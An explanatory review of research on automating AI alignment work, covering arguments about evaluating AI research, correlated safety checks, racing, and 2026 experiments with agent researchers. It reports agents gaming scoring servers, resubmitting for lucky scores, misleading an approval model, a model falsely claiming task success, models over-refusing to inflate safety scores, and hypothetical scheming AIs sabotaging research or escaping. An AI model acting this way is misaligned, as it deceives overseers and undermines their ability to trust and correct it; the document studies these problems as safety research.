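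When an AI system's work is too hard to judge, people have to rely on what they know about the system. Suppose they can check its answers to physics problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2 but not level 3. They can train it on level 1 and see how well it does on level 2. If it does well, that is some evidence that training on level 2 would also carry over to level 3. With thousands of experiments like this, researchers could learn a lot about how AI systems behave on unfamiliar tasks. But the evidence is worthless if the system behaves well only where it expects people to check.

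### Empirical and conceptual research

Carlsmith thinks how hard research is to evaluate depends mostly on what people can check it against. In some research, they only need to see whether a number went up, such as a model's score on a test. In ordinary science, they also have to decide whether an experiment was worth doing and what its results mean, but further experiments can correct their mistakes. In what he calls conceptual research, they can only think and argue. His examples are philosophy, predictions about the distant future and some political debates, where people can disagree for generations.

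Whether Carlsmith counts research as conceptual has little to do with how original its ideas are. Einstein's theory of relativity required a major conceptual leap, but Carlsmith doesn't count it because people could test its predictions.

Capabilities researchers have many metrics to improve, but Carlsmith thinks much alignment research is at least as easy to check as ordinary science. For example, researchers trained language models to write insecure code and found that the models became misaligned in other ways too. Others planted hidden goals in models and studied which auditing methods could find them. Unlike biologists, these researchers can examine and alter every part of the system they study and repeat an experiment as fast as their computers allow. They also often need less computing power than capabilities researchers do.

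The conceptual part includes identifying dangers that nobody can test for yet, and developing the overall case that a system is safe. Carlsmith proposes automating empirical research first, then using a huge amount of it to find better ways of judging conceptual work. He suggests several experiments:

- Choose a recent result in string theory that an AI hasn't seen, and find out whether physicists from other fields can reproduce it with the AI's help.
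- Plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments, and measure whether AI assistance helps people find them.
- Have a model predict the future of a simulated society, then run the simulation.

He is "cautiously optimistic" that developers can reach his milestone without any major conceptual advance that experiments can't check.

One reader replied that ordinary science depends on conceptual work much more than Carlsmith allows. The reader had found two figures for how long nerve cells take to reabsorb certain chemical messengers, about 1 millisecond and about 10. Repeating the experiments would only have produced the same two figures. The reader thought one experiment wasn't measuring reabsorption at all, because the researchers had unknowingly made a mistaken assumption.

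Carlsmith answered that spotting such an assumption takes insight, but that people can usually test the idea once somebody has suggested it. The reader then asked how anyone could know that an AI wasn't missing other ideas. A person can check a gap that an AI points out in a paper, but has nothing in particular to check if the AI reports that the paper has no gaps. This is a serious difficulty for alignment, because a case that a system is safe consists largely of claims that nobody has missed anything important.

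### Why capabilities research has safer tests

Another reader thought Carlsmith had understated the difference between capabilities and alignment. Companies can ultimately measure capabilities by their revenue, or by the economy's output of chips and electricity, but people can evaluate alignment only with their own fallible judgment. A company can also retry failed capabilities research, while a failure of alignment might be permanent. The reader concluded that capabilities research might be easier to automate, however hard people worked on automating alignment research. Those least worried about this would push ahead fastest, so governments or public pressure would have to slow them down.

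Carlsmith agreed that this was very possible.

In *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (2026), Charlie Griffin of the UK government's AI Security Institute describes the problem as a tradeoff between safety and information. Researchers learn the most by testing something directly, but that may be dangerous, and a safer substitute is less informative. For example, a drug trial in patients shows more than an experiment in a petri dish, but a bad drug can kill the patients.

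Griffin's example for capabilities is an AI that learns to make money. Developers could have it trade with pretend money, then trade with real money, and finally raise the value of a company by any legal means. The tests become more direct and more expensive, but a reckless company could survive a few failures at each stage. For alignment, the most direct test would be to release a superintelligence and see whether it causes a catastrophe. Safer tests may reward research that only looks good to people.

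Carlsmith doesn't think people need to give an AI system a real chance to take power before they can trust it. He is confident that a friend won't stab him with a butcher knife, though he has never handed the friend one to find out. *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* adds the examples of rockets and nuclear power, where engineers learn enough from experiments to rely on their designs in new conditions. But people have handed each other knives many times, and rocket engineers have learned from many explosions. Nobody has a similar record of what AI systems do when they really could take power, so the evidence has to come from weaker systems or from situations in which a system mistakenly thinks it could.

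How much this matters depends partly on how different each new system is from the last. One of Griffin's readers was encouraged that AI had improved in small steps, with companies releasing models more and more often. But Aschenbrenner expected a company to complete only a few large training runs during an intelligence explosion, so the steps could become much larger when mistakes were most dangerous.

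### If the researchers are scheming

So far, the AI systems have made mistakes or tried to please their reviewers. A scheming system could also sabotage alignment research on purpose. Its work would need a much stricter review, as would the work of an employee who wanted the company to fail. The system might also do less than its best, and reviewers can't examine research it withholds. It might try to gain power in other ways, such as escaping from the company's computers or manipulating employees.

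Scheming also undermines the comparison with other sciences. A system might do excellent work in biology and capabilities research, where it has no reason to hold back, and sabotage only alignment research. If a company trusted its automated alignment researchers because its automated researchers in other fields had done well, it could be mistaken.

In April 2025, Carlsmith thought the models of the time were very unlikely to be scheming. If the first systems able to do expert-level research came soon and resembled those models, they might not scheme either. He also doubted that every automated researcher would need long-term goals, since a system could complete one short task at a time without trying to shape the future.

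Carlsmith's milestone requires AI to do every part of alignment research, including making sure that the short tasks add up to a workable plan. One of his readers worried that he was switching between a modest system that would be easy to trust and one that could do the whole job. Carlsmith replied that readers could assume the more demanding system, which pursues long-term plans and works without human help, and that little in his analysis would change. But there is less reason to hope that this kind of system won't scheme.

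If the AIs do scheme, developers might still detect it and train it away. If they can't, Carlsmith considers using the scheming AIs under close guard, an idea he says "should scare us". Developers couldn't trust these AIs, so they would need to check all of the work directly. He is more hopeful about this approach for empirical research than for conceptual research, and sees it only as a temporary measure until developers can rule out scheming. He thinks they should first look for another plan, such as holding back capabilities.

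### How honest mistakes could mislead everyone

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that automated alignment research could end in catastrophe even if no system sabotaged it. Like Griffin, they work at the AI Security Institute. They start with a plan much like Leike's and Carlsmith's, in which each generation of AI research agents helps align the next, beginning with Agent 0. Under this plan, before deploying a new agent, developers combine the evidence about it into an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the chance that the agent isn't scheming.

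Agent N therefore helps decide whether people should trust Agent N+1. The agents do more of the work in each generation, and eventually they write most of the assessment too.

The plan fails if Agent 0 is secretly scheming. It also fails if nobody can find a way to align the next agent, but then the developers know they have failed. Bowkis and colleagues are concerned with a third possibility, in which everyone does their best but the resulting assessment is convincing and wrong.

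They think this could happen because alignment research is full of fuzzy tasks, which have no clear test of success and on which competent judges may disagree. Some fuzzy tasks are easy for people to judge. Nobody can write down exactly what makes a picture show a bus, but people recognize one when they see it. On other fuzzy tasks, people repeatedly make the same kinds of mistake. An AI trained on their judgments learns to make those mistakes, and its reviewers don't notice.

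Measuring alignment is one of these tasks. Researchers can't safely give a powerful system the chance to do serious harm and see what happens, so they study substitutes, such as honesty tests or signals inside the model. They may also plant bad behavior in a weaker model and try to remove it. Someone then has to decide how much the results reveal about Agent N+1.

Scientists in other fields also misjudge evidence. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light traveled through an invisible substance called the ether. Albert Michelson and Edward Morley's 1887 experiment and Einstein's 1905 theory of special relativity eventually persuaded them to abandon this idea. Fields that can't easily test their theories, such as psychology, correct themselves less reliably. In alignment, developers might discover a mistake only after deploying a misaligned system.

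Human alignment researchers face this danger too. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect errors in AI research to be harder to find.

Training an AI to do alignment research can hide its errors because, as with RLHF, the training discourages only the mistakes that reviewers catch. Human scientists also want to please reviewers, but they don't go through millions of training updates that make their papers more convincing.

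AI systems also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. An agent might choose a file name that reveals to the model that it is being tested, which a human researcher would probably know to avoid. Models can also recognize who wrote a text from subtle clues, so an agent might reveal a test through details that no human reviewer would examine. Reviewers could look for each kind of mistake once they knew about it, but a new generation of agents might make different ones.

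Copies of an AI agent have the same weights and training, so if one overlooks a problem, the others probably will too. Human scientists are less likely to share mistakes because they have different teachers and favor different theories.

Automated researchers could also produce far more work than people can read. This would increase the total number of errors, pressure reviewers to hurry, and make it harder to see how the findings depend on each other. A careful company could use some of the extra labor to repeat important experiments. This would catch accidental errors, but not a false assumption shared by every version of the experiment.

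The last reason applies mostly to later generations of AI. Aligning superintelligence might require ideas that people can't follow at all. They would then have to accept the agents' conclusions on trust, however good the human reviewers were.

Two of these problems get worse when AI agents start to choose the measures of progress. At first, people might decide what counts as progress and have the agents try to achieve it. Later, the agents may invent their own measures. If one of those measures is subtly wrong, all the research that relies on it will be wrong in the same way.

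Bowkis and colleagues offer an argument rather than an experiment, and they don't estimate how likely such a failure is. Current models make many errors on complex work. On one set of impossible coding tasks, for instance, GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples. But Bowkis and colleagues say many such errors are still fairly easy to catch, so although these errors show that AI research needs checking, they don't show that checking will fail.

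### Ten checks with one blind spot

An assessment can also be wrong even when every study in it is correct. Suppose Agent N produces ten papers, each with some evidence that Agent N+1 isn't scheming. Together they look very reassuring, but if they all depend on the same theory of how AI systems behave and that theory is wrong, all ten could be misleading.

Using several checks for scheming helps much less if they tend to fail together. Suppose a company has ten checks, each of which misses a scheming system 30% of the time. If the checks fail independently, the chance that all ten miss it is 0.3^10, or about 6 in a million. If they share one blind spot and always fail together, the chance is 30%, the same as with a single check.

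The truth is probably somewhere in between. Suppose that 5% of scheming systems behave in a way that none of the checks can detect, and the checks are independent for the rest. Each check still misses 30% of scheming systems overall, but about 5% get past all ten, more than 8,000 times as many as if the checks were fully independent. Adding another hundred checks with the same blind spot would make almost no difference. Three fully independent checks would do better, since only 2.7% of scheming systems would get past all three.

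To turn this into a safety assessment, suppose that before running the ten checks, the company thought there was a 20% chance that the new system was scheming. Suppose also that a system that isn't scheming passes every check. The new system passes all ten.

| How the checks fail | Chance that all ten miss a scheming system | Chance that the system is scheming after it passes |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | About 6 in a million | About 1.5 in a million |
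| Together on 5% of scheming systems, otherwise independently | 5% | About 1.2% |
| Always together | 30% | About 7% |

The company has the same ten favorable results in each row. It concludes that the danger is either negligible or about 1 in 14, depending only on how it believes those results are connected.

Researchers could investigate those connections by planting flaws in models and seeing whether the checks all miss the same ones. If they planted 300 different flaws and none got past every check, they could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such flaws would get past them all. To support the figure of 6 in a million, they would need to plant about 500,000. They could also only plant the kinds of flaw they had thought of, so the test would probably leave out the kinds they tend to overlook.

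The connections between pieces of evidence may change from one generation of AI to the next. Bowkis and colleagues imagine that Agent N+1 learns to interfere with its own training, after many papers about it had assumed that it couldn't. All those papers become unreliable at once. Safety engineers have ways to map how one piece of evidence depends on another, and Bowkis and colleagues think these might help, but a map can include only the connections that somebody has noticed.

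A company could try to avoid the problem by basing its assessment on a few decisive studies. But it would probably ask an agent to pick them from thousands of papers, and then it would have to trust the agent's choice.

### Two ways to train better judgment

Bowkis and colleagues conclude that before anyone relies on agents for these fuzzy tasks, the agents must learn to do them well. Rewarding agents for human approval won't be enough, because people also approve of wrong answers. The paper examines two alternatives that Carlsmith also discusses.

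One approach is to train an agent on an easier task and hope that the skill carries over. Developers might want it to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest. They can't easily grade that, so they train it to predict the results of existing honesty tests, which they can grade. The agent may learn a lot about how models behave, but if the existing tests don't measure honesty, it will become very good at predicting the results of bad tests. The developers also can't easily check whether the skill has carried over, because they would have to grade the harder task.

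Some people expect that training AI on more and more tasks that can be checked will make it good at everything else. They can point out that language models already write well, although good writing has no exact definition. Bowkis and colleagues reply that people are reliable judges of writing, so developers could train models on it directly. Success at writing is therefore weak evidence about how models will do on tasks that people misjudge.

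The other approach is scalable oversight, which often involves dividing a hard judgment into easier ones. This works if each part is easier to judge than the whole. But one part of a safety assessment might be deciding how much an experiment on a weak model reveals about a much stronger one, and experts may disagree about that as much as about the whole assessment.

The separate parts of a safety assessment also have to be combined. In a debate between two AI systems, a human judge may be able to settle the matter by checking one disputed step, because the whole argument fails if that step does. A safety assessment isn't a chain of logical steps. A judge could correctly find that ten studies were all sound and still not know whether they were ten independent pieces of evidence or effectively one. According to Bowkis and colleagues, no existing scalable oversight method handles this problem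 satisfactorily.

Several proposed experiments could lead to better methods. In one, some agents would hide errors in a collection of papers, and people and other agents would try to find them. In another, an agent would replace a large body of research with a few new studies that people had time to read. A second agent would then try to predict the original conclusions from those studies alone, and the studies would score higher the more accurate its predictions were. This would give people less to read, but if all the original papers shared a mistake, the highest-scoring replacement would share it too.

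Carlsmith's plan to automate empirical research first fits well with this agenda, since most of the proposed experiments are empirical. He accepts that a safety assessment is partly conceptual but hopes his milestone won't require much new conceptual work. Bowkis and colleagues, however, think even the early assessments will depend on judgments that people tend to get wrong. They also think researchers have made minimal progress in training AI to make these judgments better. If so, Carlsmith's milestone may be less helpful than it sounds, because AI could match the top experts and still get the same judgments wrong.

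### What a race adds

A reader of *Automated alignment is harder than you think* asked whether its model could cover a world with several competing powers. The paper follows a single series of agents and doesn't discuss how competing powers might affect the people reviewing those agents.

The most obvious effect of racing is that reviewers would have less time. A company with 50 people who can each review one paper a day can review about 1,000 papers a month. If its agents write 10,000 a month, people can review only a tenth of them. A company with a long lead could slow the agents down or hire more reviewers. A company with a short lead would probably have copies of the same agents review the rest, and those copies would tend to miss the same mistakes as the agents that wrote the papers.

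A race also makes a favorable assessment more valuable. If the first assessment is bad, the company can change the system and test it again until it passes. Suppose the ten checks together miss 5% of scheming systems, as in the middle row of the table. If half of the company's attempts produce a trustworthy system, it needs about two attempts on average to pass, and a passing system has a 5% chance of scheming. If only one attempt in 20 produces a trustworthy system, it needs about ten attempts, and a passing system has a 49% chance of scheming. Someone who sees only the final report can't tell these two companies apart. In practice the second company's risk may be even higher than 49%, because it learns from each failure how to satisfy the checks.

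A post on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog acknowledges this problem. It recommends surrounding a model with about half a dozen overlapping safeguards, or "bumpers", and trying again whenever one of them reveals misalignment. The author expects that no model at the relevant level could defeat them all, but admits that reusing the same tests would gradually weaken them and that the approach largely gives up on highly confident arguments for safety. The author still considers it the best option available if AI keeps improving as fast as expected, so the case for accepting weaker evidence depends partly on the assumption that nobody will slow down.

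A fatal mistake is more likely with several companies than with one. If five companies each have a 10% chance of wrongly approving a dangerous system, and their mistakes are independent, there is a 41% chance that at least one will approve it. Shared blind spots would lower that chance, because the companies would tend to be wrong about the same systems. But they would also give each company less reason to trust a rival's approval as a second opinion.

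One advantage of competition is that it gives companies a reason to develop the better evaluation methods that Carlsmith hopes to borrow from other fields. These methods should help most with errors that eventually cost companies money, such as code that doesn't run or a drug that doesn't work. They will help less with mistaken safety assessments, which may cost a company nothing until the unsafe system does something terrible.

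In March 2026, Africa expected Google DeepMind and OpenAI to catch up with Anthropic in automating research. He thought this would intensify the race, as would a belief that alignment problems would remain easy to find and fix, even late. An overconfident safety assessment would strengthen that belief. In the earlier model of racing, a country that sees a 30% chance of a successful halt should race only if its chance of solving alignment in time is above 67%. If the true chance is 60% but its automated researchers estimate 90%, its leaders will choose to race when they should seek a halt.

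## What experiments with automated alignment researchers showed in 2026

In 2026, researchers at Anthropic published two experiments in which AI agents did alignment research with little human help. The agents made rapid progress, but on problems where a computer could score every attempt. Another group gave one of the same models open-ended research questions and got much worse results.

### Back to the weak-to-strong problem

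In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues returned to the problem of training a strong model on a weaker model's answers, which OpenAI's Superalignment team had studied in 2023. Leike worked on both studies. The strong model had about four billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and its weak teacher had half a billion. The score was again the performance gap recovered (PGR), where 1 means the strong model closed the whole gap.

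The main task was to predict which of two chatbot responses people would prefer, the kind of task on which Burns and colleagues had their lowest PGR. Two researchers on the new study first spent seven days tuning four existing methods, the best of which reached a PGR of 0.23.

They then gave the problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model. Each copy had its own workspace, where it could propose a method, write the code and train the models. The agents couldn't see the correct answers, but they could send predictions to a server for scoring as often as they liked. They shared findings and code. After five days and a combined 800 hours of work, their best method had a PGR of 0.97. This cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

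The agents had more time than the two people, who would have worked about 112 hours in total at eight hours a day. The agents were also free to invent new methods, while the people were adjusting old ones. But the improvement is too large to dismiss on those grounds.

Some of the agents' methods were fairly simple. One checked whether the weak teacher gave the same label to examples that the strong model treated as similar, since matching labels were more likely to be right. It then trained the strong model on the half of the examples that scored best on this and a few related signals, and reached a PGR of 0.75. Another method showed the strong model each pair of responses in both orders and favored versions of the model that confidently preferred the same response each time. It reached a PGR of 0.93.

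Wen and colleagues say they spent far less time understanding and checking such methods than inventing them would have taken. This supports Leike's claim that evaluating research is easier than doing it, at least for research whose results can be scored numerically.

People still helped by giving each agent a vague starting direction, such as using interpretability tools. Without this, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress. Anthropic's summary of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), reports that even without a starting direction, they reached almost three times the human score. The agents also did worse when the researchers made them follow a fixed sequence of steps.

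### Whether the methods worked elsewhere

The researchers took two methods that the agents had developed on chat responses and tried them on judging math answers and code. According to Anthropic, the best method had a PGR of 0.94 on math and 0.47 on code, which was still twice the human baseline. The other reached 0.75 on math but made the strong model worse on code. It relied heavily on the strong model's own first guesses, which were much less accurate for code.

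Wen and colleagues also tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a far larger model, using the system Anthropic uses to train its commercial models. The method improved the result by half a percentage point, which could easily have been chance. Anthropic's summary calls it the agents' most effective method, but the method described in the technical report had scored only 0.78. The trial is therefore weak evidence of how the method that scored 0.97 would do on a commercial model. The researchers suspect their setup was partly responsible for the small improvement, but they also warn that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular data and models they were developed on.

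The 0.97 may be somewhat too high, because the agents could have their answers scored as many times as they wanted. An agent could change its answer to one test question, leave the rest alone, and see whether its score went up. Some agents did this to find the right answers to the five questions they were least sure about. Others trained the same model from many random starting points and kept the one that scored highest.

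The agents found more shortcuts in the math and coding tasks. One noticed that the most common answer to a math problem was usually correct, so it ignored the weak teacher. Another ran the programs it was supposed to judge. The researchers disqualified the cheating they detected, but none had predicted these tricks. Some of the shortcuts also worked on the harder math and coding questions that the researchers had set aside to test whether methods generalized, so a method that does well on unfamiliar questions may still be a trick.

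### Ten alignment failures

In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, gave agents a problem closer to the everyday work of making a model behave well. They chose ten common faults:

| Fault | What the model does wrong |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request in disguise |
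| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in material it is processing |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions to gain an advantage |
| Deception | States something it "knows" to be false when pressured |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group determine what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't |
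| Reward hacking | Exploits a flawed measure of success |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know |

The agents worked on one fault at a time, in small models with two to seven billion parameters. For each fault, they followed the same procedure:

1. Four agents searched the literature and wrote a shared survey of existing methods.
2. Five research agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, read the survey and the results so far. Each chose a method and described it in a short paper.
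3. A monitoring model checked the code. It rejected any method that used test data or had the small model imitate a stronger one.
4. The agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on a single chip.
5. A separate program scored the trained model and posted the result for all the agents to see. The agent then went back to step 2.

This went on for up to 48 hours, or until the scores stopped improving.

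For each fault, the agents had to improve scores on three to five benchmarks (standard tests). The program calculated how much of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score a method had closed on each benchmark, then combined these figures with a geometric mean, which penalizes uneven results. A method that closes 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks has an ordinary average of 57% but a geometric mean of 40%. A method that makes no progress on one benchmark scores zero overall.

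The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the fault. For all ten faults, the model trained with the leading method also outperformed the original model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The trained models did better in almost every comparison using Petri, an auditing tool in which one AI model invents situations to provoke bad behavior in another. The methods also helped with models up to 4.7 times larger.

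These tests make the results more convincing than those of the earlier study, since the agents couldn't practice on the unseen benchmarks or on Petri. In another experiment, teams of 12 agents spent a week training much larger models, with 32 and 72 billion parameters, to avoid ten kinds of harm at once. The average Petri score, on a scale from 1 to 10 where lower is safer, fell from 6.20 to 4.92 for the smaller model and from 6.54 to 4.30 for the larger. In this experiment, though, the agents used Petri scores to guide their search.

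### How much depended on the tests

The agents succeeded partly because people had given them good tests. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, a later version of the August paper, reports that when agents had only one prompt-injection benchmark to improve, their best method closed 70.9% of the gap on it. The same method closed 2.0% of the gap on a second benchmark and made the model worse by 11.9% on a third.

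Even with several benchmarks, a better score didn't always mean a safer model. In the deception experiment, the original model had a Petri audit score of 7.5. A method from the middle of the agents' rankings lowered this to 5.4, and the winning method lowered it to 5.7. That difference is within the margin of error, so the winning method's higher benchmark score brought no measurable improvement in the audit. The researchers checked this for only two faults, and they leave open whether the benefits really level off.

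A model can also look safer by refusing more requests. In the week-long run on the 32-billion-parameter model, the winning method scored 21.6. Another method scored 48.0, but the researchers' program rejected it because the model had begun to refuse harmless requests. The program rejected 73 methods in that run, and 69 of them had this problem. The researchers had expected it and added a check in advance, which they hadn't been able to do for the tricks in the weak-to-strong study.

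Checks for lost ability were less strict. All ten of the reported models became worse at following precise instructions, although Anthropic's summary says the agents found fixes for all ten faults "without degrading capabilities". For five of the faults, the instruction-following score fell by 9.5 to 12 percentage points. These fixes still passed because the check had too few questions to reliably detect a drop smaller than about 11 to 13 points.

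The later version of the paper describes the results more cautiously. Its title replaces "Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures" with "Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures", and it adds "largely" to the original results section's claim that the methods preserve general capability. The new title is more accurate because the agents worked only on faults that people already knew how to define and measure.

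### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 people to propose methods. Each had worked in AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on at least one of the faults. They had up to eight hours for each idea and submitted 30, covering seven of the ten faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting chips, while Chen and colleagues paid the people $150 an hour.

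The contest was unequal because the people couldn't test their ideas. They wrote proposals, which the researchers implemented and scored. The agents could try about 150 methods for each fault and learn from every score. If a small flaw reduced a method's score to zero, an agent could correct it an hour later, but a person had no chance to. For three of the seven faults, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero.

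Choosing the best of so many attempts also favors lucky ones. If all 150 methods were equally good, but each score had a random error of about 3 percentage points (one standard deviation), the highest score would be about 8 points too high on average. The best of four human ideas, roughly the number for each fault, would be only about 3 points too high. The unseen benchmarks and the audits help show that the agents' gains were real, but they don't make the comparison with people fairer.

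In its summary, Anthropic says the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception and people closed 20%. The first figure is the average for the agents' winning methods across several runs, while the second is the average for all the human proposals. In Anthropic's comparison of the best method from each side, the agents' was only 20% better. Both methods used the same main idea, training the model to give the same answer under pressure as it gives without pressure. So at least one person had found a very good approach within eight hours, without running an experiment.

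Chen and colleagues say this isn't a direct comparison. They suggest a division of labor in which people choose or build the tests, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find.

In another experiment, 30 runs started from a human researcher's idea, and in 30 others the agents chose their own direction. Both groups did about equally well. But all the agents had read the existing literature, and they relied on it heavily. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods used a single published technique. This suggests that the agents didn't need an additional idea from a person but still depended on ideas that people had already published.

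### One Claude model trains another

The August study also tested something like the handover in Leike's plan. Claude Sonnet 5 had to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 could write training data but couldn't invent new training methods. It tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours, and the best closed 65% of the gap to a perfect Petri score across the ten faults. The released version of Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%.

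Sonnet 5's solution needed only about 2,400 training examples, which Anthropic says made it about 15,000 times more efficient than the company's normal procedure. But the normal procedure has to prepare a model for everything its users might ask, while Sonnet 5 was working on ten known faults. Sonnet 5 was also trying to raise the model's score on the same kind of audit that produced the final figures.

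The trial shows that a model can do useful alignment work on a successor at close to commercial scale. However, the two models were nearly equal, with scores of 156 and 158 on an index of general capability, so Sonnet 5 didn't have to supervise a much smarter system. Opus 4.8 had already received some alignment training, and nobody suggested that it was scheming. The researchers also didn't test whether the improvements would survive further training on other tasks. Aschenbrenner had warned that such training could teach a model harmful goals.

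### Cheating in the August study

After the main experiments, a monitoring system checked the records of all 1,601 attempts, including the agents' written reasoning, and found cheating in 39, or 2.4%. In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method hoping for a luckier score. In ten, the training data imitated a benchmark, and in eight, an agent tried to mislead the model that approved proposals. Some attempts fell into more than one group. Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its fault, and the researchers didn't report any of the 39 as a winning method.

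Cheating may have been more common, because the 2.4% includes only what the monitor caught. Opus 4.8, which was also doing the research, made the final judgment on each suspicious case, so it may have missed cheating that its copies didn't recognize as cheating either. Anthropic is "cautiously optimistic" that it caught most of the cheating, since Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal its intentions in its reasoning. The paper warns that these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection and that a more determined one might manipulate its evaluations.

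The monitor did not check for the honest but undetected errors that worry Bowkis and colleagues. Chen and colleagues chose measurable faults partly to avoid such errors, so their study can't show how serious that danger is.

### Empirical, conceptual and direct work

In an article published by the research organization Forethought, Owen Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, divides the field in a way that makes it easier to see what these agents did:

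- **Empirical research** uses experiments to learn more about alignment, once someone has decided what to aim for.
- **Conceptual research** works out what to aim for and how to measure it.
- **Direct work** makes a particular AI system more aligned, for example by improving its training data.

The weak-to-strong study and most of the August study were empirical. The trial with Sonnet 5 was mainly direct work, because its purpose was to improve a particular model.

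People did nearly all the conceptual work. They decided that PGR was a good measure of progress, chose the ten faults, and inspected about 25 examples from each benchmark before accepting it. They also anticipated that the agents might make models refuse too much. Cotton-Barratt notes that designing tests is often the hardest part of what people usually call empirical research. He counts it as conceptual because AI is likely to automate the rest of that research much sooner.

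He expects AI to become good at empirical alignment research and capabilities research at about the same time, because the two require similar skills. He therefore sees little reason for people to work on automating empirical alignment research, since it will probably happen anyway. He would rather they prepared better measurements for the automated researchers to use, or helped automate conceptual research.

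Wen and colleagues agree that the main difficulty will move from having and testing ideas to designing good evaluations, but they are more hopeful that empirical progress could help. If agents found a weak-to-strong method that worked on many kinds of task, developers could use it to train agents for research that has no clear score. So far, their best method has worked well on chat and math and only moderately well on code, and they haven't tried it on a task without a score.

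Cotton-Barratt also warns that developers may become better at aligning systems than at measuring whether they have succeeded. Those who choose the highest-scoring method could then end up with a less aligned system than if they had followed their best judgment. The deception result shows that agents can keep raising a score after audit results stop improving, but it doesn't show that choosing by score works worse than using judgment.

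### Open-ended research

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) describes a study in which agents had to make more of the decisions themselves. The researchers took the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. They gave each question to an agent without showing it the paper or suggesting an approach, and asked it to write a paper good enough for the conference. One of the original authors then graded the result.

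One question was about the personas that language models can adopt and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a certain kind of model no longer resembles its training data. Both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, the same model that did well on the ten faults. Each had six days, $3,000 for running the model and a separate budget for chips.

The agents handled the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, fixed problems with their computers and ran hundreds of experiments, with only minor technical help. Before the study, nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

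But both papers were poor. The reviewers gave the personas paper a 2 and the other a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. David Africa reviewed the personas paper and called its experiments and methods "bizarre, and hard to understand". He had argued in March that AI was unlikely to replace human judgment in such research soon. The second reviewer said that the agent had tried a few signals without success and then wrongly concluded that no useful signal existed.

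Both agents began with sensible ideas similar to those of the original authors, but abandoned the most ambitious ones after small, weak experiments. The personas agent had planned to explore different approaches for 42 hours but stopped after five. Both left more than half of their budget for running the model unspent. They also asked other AI systems to review their drafts, and these reviews identified many of the flaws that the human experts later found. The agents responded mostly by adding caveats and making more modest claims, when they should have changed their approach.

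This last result gives some hope for automated research, because a system that can recognize bad research could help train another to do better. But, as Kirgis and colleagues point out, both papers they tested it on were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would also have been right about them.

The study has other limits. It covered only two questions, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. The reviewers may also have preferred their own approach to the question. The researchers repeated one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, and saw nearly all the same problems. They found no significant cheating in the main experiments. If anything, the agents gave up too quickly on their most exciting claims.

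The contrast with the August study is still informative because the same model did the work in both. The agents received a score after each attempt at the ten faults and could keep whatever worked, but on the open-ended questions they had to decide for themselves whether an idea had failed or had only been tested badly. They were bad at making this judgment, which is closer to the conceptual part of alignment research than working on the ten faults was.

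### Automation of capabilities research

Companies have also reported rapid progress in automating AI research as a whole. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised the work Claude led, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of its research and development Claude led.

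OpenAI said the same month, in *Research acceleration*, that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that can complete well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the work and set research priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention.

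Kirgis and colleagues also mention OpenAI's statement that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks, though OpenAI didn't include this in its 81-page report on the model. In another of their examples, the company Prime Intellect reported that agents had beaten its human baseline at speeding up the training of a small language model. Like the alignment studies, this experiment had a clear numerical score.

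Nearly all these figures come from companies reporting on their own systems. The share of work that Claude leads also doesn't measure how much faster research gets. If Claude instantly finished the 26% of the work it leads, and the other 74% took as long as before, research would be only about 1.35 times faster. The speed-up could be larger if the people who used to do that 26% moved to other work, or smaller if they spent their time checking Claude's work.

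### What the results say about relative speed

None of these studies measures whether automation speeds up alignment research more than capabilities research, and that difference largely determines whether alignment can be finished first. Anthropic's 26% figure covers research and development as a whole, so it can't show which of the two is gaining more.

The alignment studies don't establish how much agents speed up alignment research either. Wen and colleagues' agents reached a PGR of 0.97 in five days, but nobody knows how long people would have needed to match that. In the August study, agents took 6.4 hours to beat proposals that had taken people up to eight hours. The ratio of eight to 6.4 hours, 1.25, is a poor measure of speed-up because only the agents could run experiments. A reliable figure for these tasks would still leave out the conceptual work.

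Researchers could measure relative speed by giving the same agents several alignment problems and several capabilities problems that take people about equally long. They would have to count both the agents' time and the human time needed to set up and check the work. Some of the problems would need to be open-ended, since agents may do equally well in both fields when there is a score to improve.

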